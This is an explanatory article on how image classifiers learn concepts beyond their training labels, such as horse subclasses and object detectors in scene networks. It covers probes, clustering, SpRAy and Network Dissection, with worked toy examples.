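# Concepts that neural networks learn beyond their training labels, and the layers where they are found

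## Labels, layers and concepts that nobody labelled

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "horse", "cow" or "car". Engineers train it on photographs that people have already labelled. For each photograph, a training program compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers inside it, so that the right name scores a little higher next time. The program checks only the label, and a horse galloping across a field and a horse's head that fills the frame are both labelled "horse", so training doesn't require the network to tell them apart.

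The difference between the two photographs often persists throughout the network. Researchers have found distinctions and parts in trained networks that nobody labelled, including groups of similar horse pictures and units that respond to one kind of object. It is not obvious why a network would keep them. These findings are also easy to misjudge, because some distinctions were present before training began and others do not affect the network's answers.

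### Inside a small classifier

Suppose the photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network processes this list in a series of steps called layers, and each layer works on the numbers produced by the layer before. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the image and the last $a$ is the output.

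A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies some of the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and, in many designs, turns a negative total into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that photograph. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image. All of a layer's activations together are its representation of the photograph. The last layer produces one score for each name on the list, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

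Layers near the photograph are called early (or lower) layers, and layers near the answer are called late (or higher) layers. The labels apply directly only to the last layer. Training also adjusts the weights in earlier layers, based on how each weight affected the final score, but nobody specifies what a unit in the middle should respond to. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, therefore treat any neat separation of the classes in the middle layers as a by-product of training.

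### What "beyond the labels" can mean

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in image networks, defines a concept as any notion that ordinary language can describe and that someone could attach as an extra label to an image or a patch of it. Examples include whole scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The review focuses mainly on concepts missing from the network's output, such as body parts in a network that only reports pedestrians. Such a concept is latent if one can read it from the network's representations even though no training label named it. The term "latent concept" covers three rather different things.

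A subclass is a narrower category inside a labelled one, which is called the superclass. "Horse's head in close-up" is a subclass of "horse", so the label "horse" is true of the photograph but less specific. Parts and objects are things in the picture rather than kinds of the labelled category. A wheel, for example, can appear in a street scene, but also in pictures with other labels, such as garages and car parks. Context is whatever tends to accompany the labelled thing without belonging to it, like the grass behind a horse.

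Parts, context and subclasses differ in how clearly they help a network predict its labels. Parts are plainly useful, and one detector can serve several classes. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, mentions fur, paws and eyes, which help with both cats and dogs. Context helps as long as new photographs come from the same sort of places as the training photographs. It is least clear why a network would learn subclasses, since a photograph of a head and one of a full body get the same label.

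### Low and high, coarse and fine

Räz also repeats the usual account of what the layers represent. Early layers represent colours and textures, later ones represent body parts such as eyes and ears or complex textures such as fur, and the last ones represent whole animals. This account covers only the scale from low-level concepts (simple local patterns such as an edge or a colour) to high-level ones (objects, scenes, meanings).

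How coarse or fine a category is, meaning how narrowly it divides the data, is separate from its level. When the categories are training labels, this is called label granularity. "Horse's head" is finer than "horse" but no lower in level, because recognising a head requires ears, eyes and a muzzle in the right arrangement. "Green" is low-level but very coarse, since it covers a large share of outdoor photographs. So even if the usual account is right about colours and animals, we cannot use it to predict the layer at which a network would separate heads from full bodies.

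"Grass" can name concepts at two different scales, which are easy to confuse. It can mean a streaky green texture, a low-level concept that a unit could respond to from a few pixels, or it can mean a scene, such as the meadow in which a horse stands. A unit cannot detect the scene if its receptive field (the patch of the image that can influence it) covers only those few pixels.

### Why a network might draw distinctions it does not need

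*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) describes two ways a network can learn a broad class. It can learn only the features that all the subclasses share, or it can learn separate features for each subclass and combine them afterwards.

A horse classifier might learn separate units for bodies and heads. In a late layer, unit A responds to a torso on four legs, and unit B responds to ears, eyes and a muzzle. The last layer adds A and B to get the score for "horse", so a full-body photograph scores well through A and a close-up of the head through B. The network needs both units because the two pictures share no simple pattern of pixels. It therefore distinguishes bodies from heads, even though both get the same label. If every horse photograph showed the same distinctive coat, one unit for the coat would be enough, and the network might learn little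 about heads and bodies. According to Nguyen and Kornblith, whether a network learns separate units or a shared one depends on how visually similar the members of a class are.

There is also pressure against finer distinctions. Räz argues that concepts compete for finite room in a layer, and that irrelevant detail leads to overfitting, in which a network fits its training pictures at the expense of new ones. Räz concedes that it is unclear how scarce this room is, since many successful networks have far more weights than their task seems to require. The extreme case of losing distinctions within a class is neural collapse, in which the last-layer representations of the class tend to shrink towards a single point late in training. So the argument from different-looking inputs shows how finer distinctions can arise, but not that they must arise or that they last.

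Some distinctions need no such explanation, because they are already present in the image and the network doesn't remove them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to name just one of the three. The other two properties were harder to read from the networks after training than before, but still readable well above chance. In AlexNet, a convolutional network, colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer even before training, when all the weights were random.

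### Clustering and linear probes on six photographs

Here are six photographs, all with the label "horse", and invented activations for units A and B.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full body, on sand | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2. Full body, on sand | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 3. Full body, on grass | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 4. Head, in a stable | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5. Head, in a stable | 1 | 9 | 10 |
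| 6. Head, on grass | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Clustering groups the photographs by the similarity of their activations, without using labels. One common procedure, k-means, begins with a chosen number of groups, say two, and a provisional centre for each, say photographs 1 and 4. It assigns every photograph to the nearer centre, which puts 1, 2 and 3 together and 4, 5 and 6 together. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, here (8, 2) and (2, 8), and assigns the photographs again. No photograph changes group, so the procedure stops. Agglomerative clustering, which Nguyen and Kornblith prefer, starts with each photograph in its own group and merges similar groups until the chosen number remains.

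The result is two unnamed groups. A person has to look at the pictures and decide what each group has in common, and the pictures usually fit more than one description. "Full body" fits photographs 1 to 3, but so does "taken from a distance" or "legs visible". Räz connects this with an old philosophical problem about reference, since a region that shows an aeroplane also shows a tube with wings. The researcher also chooses the number of groups. K-means set to three groups would return three here, whether or not a third kind of horse picture exists. If the true subclasses are on record, a researcher can name each cluster after its most common subclass and count how many images the name fits, a measure called purity. A high purity score can mislead, because six clusters of one photograph each would score perfectly.

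To build a linear probe, a researcher names a property in advance, supplies labels for it, and trains a small separate classifier on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the word "probe" for this, compare it to a thermometer. The probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. With two activations and a yes-or-no property, this amounts to drawing a straight line between two groups of points. The line A − B = 0 separates body from head, because A − B is positive for photographs 1 to 3 and negative for the rest. The line for grass is A + B = 11, and only photographs 3 and 6 lie above it.

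The two k-means groups separate body from head and don't reveal the grass, because about 94% of the spread among these six points lies along the difference between A and B, and 6% along their sum. A probe finds the grass easily if someone thinks to look for it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this condition as a limitation of the method, because it restricts research to properties that have labels and that researchers already expect to matter. The two methods are therefore complementary for studying latent concepts, since clustering can reveal a distinction nobody had in mind and probing can confirm a faint one.

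A probe can also fit meaningless labels. Two labels can be assigned to six photographs in 64 ways, and for these points a straight line can reproduce 32 of them, most of which mean nothing. Researchers therefore test probes on images the probe has not seen, and add controls. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then repeated the exercise after giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the gap between real and random tags, called selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so we learn much less about ELMo from the larger probe's success.

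An untrained copy of the network is another useful control. Alain and Bengio probed a small classifier of handwritten digits before any training and found that its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. No layer can add information about the image, so these layers only put existing information into a form that a straight line can separate. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. For example, no straight line could find a property that held whenever exactly one of two units was active. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly warns against concluding from a failed linear probe that the information is absent.

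### Readable and used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for deleting a distinction from a representation, $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2} w$, where $w$ is the direction the probe reads. In the toy representation, the direction that separates body from head is (1, −1). Deleting it moves photograph 1 from (8, 1) to (4.5, 4.5), but its score for "horse" is still 9, and the scores of the other five photographs don't change either. The distinction between body and head is left over from the way the network recognised the horse. Although it is the most conspicuous distinction in the table, and k-means found it unaided and a probe reads it without error, it does not affect the answer from this layer on.

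The faint distinction is the one that affects the score for "horse". Adding 1.5 to both activations of photograph 1 gives it the same total as a photograph on grass and raises the score from 9 to 12, even though the horse has not changed.

Neither clustering nor probing can tell these two cases apart, because both only observe the network. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful probe supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. To show that the network uses the property, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removal, as above, or by activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's run on another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Interventions have limits too. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer after removal does not prove the information was unused,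 since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that removal can damage neighbouring concepts. The choice of probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how a probe without a penalty on large weights can read a quantity accurately along a direction that fails when someone intervenes on it.

The gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses also appears in a real but small network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and keeps a list of activations for each, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing a shape predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the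 probe did poorly, but inserting a patch's activations from a two-shape image changed the answer from "1" to "2". They tested 20 pairs of images on one trained network, which is enough to show that a probe's accuracy can differ from the activations' effect on the answer, but not how often this happens.

Clusters can mislead in the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on new data. Just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no structure for the hard one, although the network needed both for its answers.

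## Horse images: the groups inside a single class

In a popular illustration of latent concepts, a network trained only on the label "horse" separates horse photographs into three groups: full bodies, heads and necks, and horses with riders. The example is not a finding about a particular classifier. The third group is harder to interpret than the other two because a rider is a separate object from the horse, and the pictures usually also show a saddle and often hurdles, so several names fit the group.

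The activations below are invented. Units A and B respond to bodies and heads, as before. Unit C is new, and nobody yet knows what it responds to.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full body, in a field | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Full body, on sand | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Head and neck, in a stable | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4. Head and neck, in a field | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 5. Mounted, at a hurdle | 7 | 2 | 8 |
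| 6. Mounted, at a hurdle | 8 | 3 | 9 |

One way to choose the number of groups for k-means is to compare the total squared distance from the photographs to the centres of their groups. The total is 204.5 with one group, 70.5 with two, 4.5 with three and 3 with four. The fourth group reduces the total very little, so three looks right, and those three groups match the illustration. With two groups, the mounted horses join the full bodies and there is no "rider" group. Real activations may not show such a clear drop. Even in this example, we can't tell what C responds to, because photographs 5 and 6 both contain a rider, a saddle and a hurdle.

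### Horse heads and mounted horses on a map

The closest documented match comes from a network that trained without any labels. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Their network places every photograph on a flat map. During training, a program crops and flips each photograph at random to make two versions of it, then adjusts the network so that the two versions land close together and other photographs stay further away. For two versions $i$ and $j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ on the map, the loss is

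$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{1/(1+d_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i} 1/(1+d_{ik}^2)}$$

and it is small when $i$ lies much nearer to $j$ than to anything else.

Böhm and his co-authors then inspected the clusters on the map and named them by hand. Horse heads formed one cluster and mounted horses another. The remaining horses separated by colour instead of forming a single "full body" group. Birds split into heads, small birds, and large running birds such as ostriches, while cars split mainly by colour. One unusually dense strip of cars contained 163 almost identical images of the same three cars, so it reflects duplicates in the collection rather than a kind of car.

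The map of horse groups is not evidence that training a classifier on labels would produce the same groups. The training described above pushes the network to separate each photograph from all the others, which helps keep heads and mounted horses apart. The label "horse" adds no such pressure. When Böhm and colleagues mapped the representation of a classifier trained on labels, they saw little structure within the classes. The classifier may still have distinguished heads from mounted horses, because a flat map can hide faint differences that a probe would find.

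### SpRAy and the source tag

A set of horse groups is well documented for classifiers trained on labels, but these are groups of explanations for the classifiers' scores. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes for each photograph a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the "horse" score, then clusters the heatmaps.

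To make the heatmap, a program starts from the score and works backwards, dividing it at each step among the units that produced it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of the score already assigned to unit $j$, called its relevance, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ in the previous layer contributed to $j$. In the toy classifier, where the score is A + B, a photograph with activations 8 and 1 scores 9, of which unit A receives 8 and unit B receives 1. The program repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The exact rule varies with the type of layer, but the principle is that the shares add up to the score.

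SpRAy then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same shape and size and links each one to those most similar to it. If the heatmaps formed four connected groups with no links between them, the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the links, would have exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. A few links between groups would make some of those eigenvalues slightly larger than zero, but a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue would still suggest four groups. Researchers can use this jump, called the eigengap, to estimate the number of groups.

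Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies that the classifier used for the horse photographs. One relied on the horse and its rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom of the picture, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

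The classifier that used these four strategies was a Fisher-vector model, not a deep network. It describes small areas of a picture with a fixed formula for the directions of edges and compares these descriptions with 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole picture and for seven smaller regions, and a linear classifier turns the results into a score. The model has no stack of hidden layers that training on the labels could have shaped, so the four groups aren't evidence of what such layers contain.

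Lapuschkin and colleagues also took a deep network that others had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC, and ran the same photographs through it. The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses in the test photographs, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector model and 81.6% for the deep network. The Fisher-vector model stopped classifying a horse photograph as "horse" when the source tag was removed, and it classified a sports car as "horse" when the tag was pasted in. Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's decision, and the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the ImageNet training, because the network had already been trained on many more animals, including a class for sorrel horses.

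The deep network also had a shortcut, for aeroplanes. It accepts only square images, so a program padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this mostly added strips of plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated on these strips. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. A chest X-ray classifier that relies on chest drains has a similar shortcut. SpRAy can therefore reveal distinct strategies in a deep network, but the famous horse groups are not an example of this.

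SpRAy compares heatmaps, not activations. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence was, so two photographs can have similar heatmaps even though the network represents their contents quite differently. Heatmaps can also differ when the network represents the contents similarly. The source tag probably produced two groups because resizing portrait and landscape heatmaps to the same shape puts the tag in different places, although most people would call using the tag one strategy in either orientation.

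### Splitting a class inside a deep network

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for groups within each class by comparing the activations of a close variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each class, they took about 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in the second-to-last layer. They reduced each list to 50 numbers, keeping the directions along which the photographs differed most. They then placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, and divided the map into ten groups using k-means.

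They then made a picture for each group. A program averaged the 15 photographs nearest the group's centre and, starting from this blurry average, changed the pixels step by step to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\Phi(x) - R(x)\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the activation of the unit for the class and $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural-looking images. For "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit and vegetables from one group, a scene with a cashier from another and a shopfront seen from the car park from a third. All of them strongly activated the same output unit.

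A picture that matches its group adds only fairly weak evidence to the clusters, because starting from the group's average makes the result more likely to resemble the group. A mismatch is more informative. The photographs of bell peppers included a clear group of stuffed ones, but when the program started from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest that the network may never have connected the stuffing with the label, or that whole peppers are much more common.

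Nguyen and colleagues also looked at units in earlier layers. In the first two convolutional layers, the pictures for one unit hardly differed. From the third layer on, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, in later layers also in the number of objects, and eventually in the whole scene. For example, one picture showed an ostrich's face in close-up and another showed a pair of ostriches at a distance. Of the examples here from networks trained on labels, this is the closest to the contrast between a horse's head and its full body, although the researchers chose the units by hand to show their variety.

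A distinction within a class can also appear in the first layer. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered the activations of entire layers. In the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits, they found separate groups for left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s, all of which have the label "1". The slant of a stroke is a simple local pattern, but separating a horse's head from its body requires combining several parts, so we should expect that distinction in later layers.

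Similarities between classes also change from layer to layer. *Summit* (2019), a tool for visualising what a network has learned, shows which classes the network represents most similarly to ImageNet's "horsecart" class. In early layers these were machines such as harvesters and snowploughs, in middle layers they were animals such as bison and oxen, and in the final convolutional layer they were machines again. The network had features for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in later layers, saddled horses' bodies. A researcher who clustered only one layer could therefore conclude that a horsecart was mainly an animal or mainly a vehicle, depending on the layer.

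CRAFT, a method that Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such differences between layers. It cuts photographs that the network assigns to one class into smaller crops and collects their activations in a matrix $X$, with one row for each crop. It then approximates $X$ as the product of two matrices with no negative entries, $X \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is a pattern across the units and a candidate concept, and each row of $U$ shows how much of each pattern is in one crop.

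If we treat the photographs in the table above as crops, and the three patterns are (8, 1, 0), (1, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 8), then photograph 5, with activations (7, 2, 8), is 0.86 of the first pattern plus 0.14 of the second and 1 of the third. K-means had to put this photograph in a single group, whereas factorization describes it as a horse's body with something added, which is closer to what a mounted horse is.

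If one pattern seems to cover several things, CRAFT takes the crops that contain the most of it and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. Late layers may have merged things that lead to the same label, a step toward neural collapse, while an earlier layer may still keep them apart. In the toy example, this might split the third pattern into riders and hurdles. The researcher still has to choose how many patterns to look for and examine the crops to see what they show.

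Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method from Dreyer and colleagues, combines elements of SpRAy and activation clustering. It uses relevance, as SpRAy does, but records the relevance of each hidden unit instead of each pixel, which gives a list of values for every photograph. For each class, PCX fits several overlapping bell-shaped distributions to these lists, and the photographs nearest the centres serve as prototypes of the different ways the network reaches its answer. Adding up each channel's relevance over all positions in the image makes the position of a tag matter much less, so portrait and landscape photographs with the same tag would probably no longer form separate groups.

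Another method, local concept embeddings, by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, uses photographs in which someone has outlined a named object, such as a car. For each photograph separately, a program finds the weighted mixture of channels that best reproduces the outline. Researchers then cluster the weights from all the photographs. Near and distant cars can form separate clusters, which suggests that the network represents them differently. A single probe for "car" would average over this difference.

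### The names and the number of groups

In almost all of these methods, people choose the names of the groups and often the number of groups. A serious objection is therefore that "rider" may be the observer's concept, and that the network may have only grouped pictures that an observer can describe this way.

The same collection of pictures can be grouped in very different ways. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023) describes a program that writes a description of each photograph and groups the photographs by whatever criterion a user asks for. The program sorted one collection of photographs of human actions into 40 groups by action, 10 by location and 4 by mood. In one photograph, a man reaches over a fence towards a white horse. The program first labelled the action "petting a horse" and then put the picture in a group named "interacting with horse", while the official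 label was "feeding a horse". All three are reasonable. These results are not evidence about hidden layers, because the program groups written descriptions, but they show that a tidy set of groups proves little about which criterion a network uses.

The number of groups is also hard to determine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set it to ten by hand and say that how to find the true number is an open question. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski used HDBSCAN to avoid setting a number. This algorithm forms a group wherever photographs are densely packed and can leave out stray ones. The count still depended on other decisions. Using more photographs generally produced more groups. In an early layer of one ImageNet network, pictures with artificial white backgrounds formed three groups when the researchers used each channel's average activation over the image, but mostly one group when they also included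 how much the activation varied from place to place. Neither count is wrong, but each reflects how the researchers summarized the activations as well as the network itself.

One reply is that people tend to agree about the names. Bäuerle and colleagues sent groups of pictures to eight machine-learning practitioners without saying what the groups were supposed to show, and the practitioners' titles were mostly similar. For the group of upright ones, for example, people wrote "straight line" or "straight one". *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) reports a study of clusters from ResNet-18 and VGG16, each illustrated with eight cats and eight dogs. Most votes for each cluster went to fewer than three of the 13 concepts on offer, and participants with and without a computing background agreed.

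But people can agree on a name that doesn't fit the whole cluster. In one cluster from the same study, participants saw the muzzle in the dogs, but the eyes, the area below them and the whiskers in the cats. The name "parts of the face" would cover all of these but hide the difference. People also have less room to disagree when they choose from a fixed list of concepts than when they write their own. Agreement shows that the pictures look alike to people, but Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski warn that a name everyone accepts may not reflect what the model responds to. User studies are a good check on one researcher's interpretation, but they can't rule out a mistake that most people would make.

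### Testing a name

A better reply to the objection is that we can use a name to make predictions about new photographs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tests names this way by training a linear probe for each named concept and scoring it on held-out images. We could test "rider" the same way.

This only works if the test photographs distinguish between the possible names. If all the riders are at horse shows and all the other horses are in fields, a classifier that detects hurdles will get a perfect score for "rider". Suppose we add a mounted horse on a beach and a riderless horse beside a hurdle to the toy example. If unit C has an activation of 1 for the first and 9 for the second, it was detecting hurdles rather than riders. SpRAy's second strategy suggests that this is a realistic worry. We also can't assume that a group in a late layer concerns the animal rather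 than its surroundings, since MIT CSAIL lists several units labelled "grass" in the fifth convolutional layer of one network.

Even when a name passes these tests, showing that the network uses the distinction still takes an intervention. The source tag is a particularly clear example. A lower score after cutting out the tag could have several causes, because removing something can damage a picture in other ways. Pasting the tag next to a sports car and getting the answer "horse" is much stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the tag. Cutting out the tag had little effect on the deep network, which shows that one classifier can depend on a feature of the photographs that is irrelevant to another with nearly the same accuracy.

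Removing a rider from a photograph is harder than removing a line of text. Erasing the rider also removes most of the saddle and leaves a patch where the horse's back should be, so a change in the score might have nothing to do with the rider. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the activations instead. CRAFT, for example, varies the amounts of its patterns and measures how much the class score changes. If the score for "horse" in the toy example is still A + B, setting unit C to zero in photograph 5 leaves the score at 9. The group of mounted horses would then matter as little to the answer as the distinction between body and head did.

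## Scene classifiers that learn to detect objects

Besides divisions within a labelled class, such as full bodies, heads and mounted horses, a network can learn to detect things that have no label. The best-documented case is a network trained only to classify scenes. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015, first circulated in 2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network with the AlexNet design on 2.4 million photographs from the Places database. Each photograph had one of 205 scene labels, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and no label marked a bed or a painting. The network correctly classified 50.0% of test photographs.

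The researchers first tested which parts of a photograph the network needed to recognize the scene. They started with correctly classified pictures in which people had outlined every object. A program repeatedly deleted the object that mattered least to the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, but the wall in only 28%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the reduced bookshop pictures. Objects therefore provide much of the evidence for a scene, but this test doesn't show whether any particular unit detects them.

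### Sixty pictures per unit

For each unit, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues picked the photographs that activated it most from a set of about 200,000. They placed a random patch, 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 positions on each of these photographs and recorded how much the unit's activation changed each time. A large change meant that the activation depended on the covered spot. They averaged these results to find the receptive field that the unit uses in practice. In the last convolutional layer, a unit could in principle draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the part that affected its activation was about 72 pixels wide on average.

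Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at 60 pictures for each unit, with only the relevant region visible. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and chose a type for the theme, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each set included three pictures that they had to reject, as a check on their attention. A unit's precision is the share of pictures that fitted the theme. Workers named one unit "lamps", with a precision of 84%, and another "shrubs", with 54%. The researchers counted types only among units with a precision above 75%, which excluded about 40% of the units in each layer.

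In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each of the six preferred a particular type of lamp. A few of the "objects", such as arcades and cemeteries, are practically scenes themselves, so the lamps and people are better evidence that the network learned concepts beyond its labels. The researchers also examined a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, whose labels do name objects. Fifteen of its units responded to dogs, but it had fewer object detectors than the scene network.

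Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two explanations for why units detected lamps and buildings but not door handles: how often an object appears, and how much it helps to identify the scene. In 8,220 other photographs of the same kinds of scene, the number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and at 0.84 with the number of scenes for which it was the most informative object. These correlations do not establish the cause, but the second is consistent with the idea that training produces detectors for parts of a scene because they help to predict its label.

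### Network Dissection, step by step

Asking people about every unit is slow, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a fixed collection of labelled pictures called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The labels for objects and parts apply to individual pixels, marking, for example, which pixels show grass and which show a horse.

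The method starts by running all the pictures through the network. For each unit $k$, a program finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. The unit's map of activations is coarser than the picture, so the program enlarges it to the same size and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k$. The program then lays the mask over $L_c$, the pixels labelled with a concept $c$, and computes the intersection over union (IoU):

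$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over all pictures with labels of the relevant type. The score ranges from 0, when the mask and the labelled pixels never overlap, to 1, when they coincide everywhere. The unit receives the label with the highest score if that score is at least 0.04.

Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels, of which 30,000 are grass. The mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, or 5,000, and 4,000 of these are grass. Together the mask and the grass cover 5,000 + 30,000 − 4,000 = 31,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000 / 31,000, or about 0.13.

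That score seems low for a unit whose strongest responses fall on grass four times out of five, but the mask is much smaller than the grass. Even a unit that responded only to grass would score just 5,000 / 30,000, or about 0.17. A unit could reach 0.04 with about 1,350 of its 5,000 pixels on grass, and it would then be called a grass unit although 73% of its strongest responses lay elsewhere. A score of 0.04 is therefore a low bar for calling a unit a detector, though it is well above the 0.004 or so that a randomly scattered mask would score.

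### Counts by layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives counts for all five convolutional layers of the scene network. The counts are based on descriptions that workers wrote and other workers confirmed, not on IoU scores.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
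| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours make up 63% of the described units in the first layer and 6% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The layers in between are mixed. The third already has 109 object units, and the fourth has the most texture units.

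To test the automatic labels, the same study asked raters whether each label fitted most of the pictures for a unit, without telling them whether a person or the program had supplied it. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Raters accepted only 39% of the program's labels for textures in the fifth layer. Some disagreements between the program and people are differences in wording, as when the program chose "crosswalk" for a unit that people described as "horizontal lines".

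### Random combinations of units

Bau and colleagues tested whether any mixture of units would match at least one of the 1,197 concepts. They applied a random rotation to the fifth layer, which made each of the 256 new units a weighted sum of the old ones but preserved the distances between pictures in the representation. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

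The rotation removes no information, because a later layer could reverse it. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers of a similar scene network, it reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A linear probe would also find the same information in both versions. But the rotation destroys the alignment between single units and concepts that people can name. A network doesn't need this alignment to classify well, so the alignment must come from how the network was built and trained.

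### Grass units during training

MIT CSAIL publishes lists of every unit's best label at different stages of training. At iteration 12,164, slightly more than one pass through the photograph collection, 88 of the 256 units in the fifth layer reached 0.04. They covered only 29 concepts because many units shared a label. Ten were labelled "grass", nine "sky" and ten "snowy mountain".

The list from MIT CSAIL shows that 102 units reached 0.04 by iteration 1,200,818, covering 64 concepts. The number of object units had only risen from 49 to 53, but the number of different objects had doubled from 16 to 32. No unit was still labelled "sky" at that threshold, and only one was labelled "snowy mountain". Two units matched "horse", both at 0.06. The counts were similar at another late stage, with 99 units and 61 concepts, so they seem to have levelled off.

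Six of the ten grass units kept their label, and the best rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Of the other four, one became a "tree" unit, one came to match a studded texture, and two fell below 0.04. Other units also changed labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe two that responded to roads before they responded to cars and aeroplanes.

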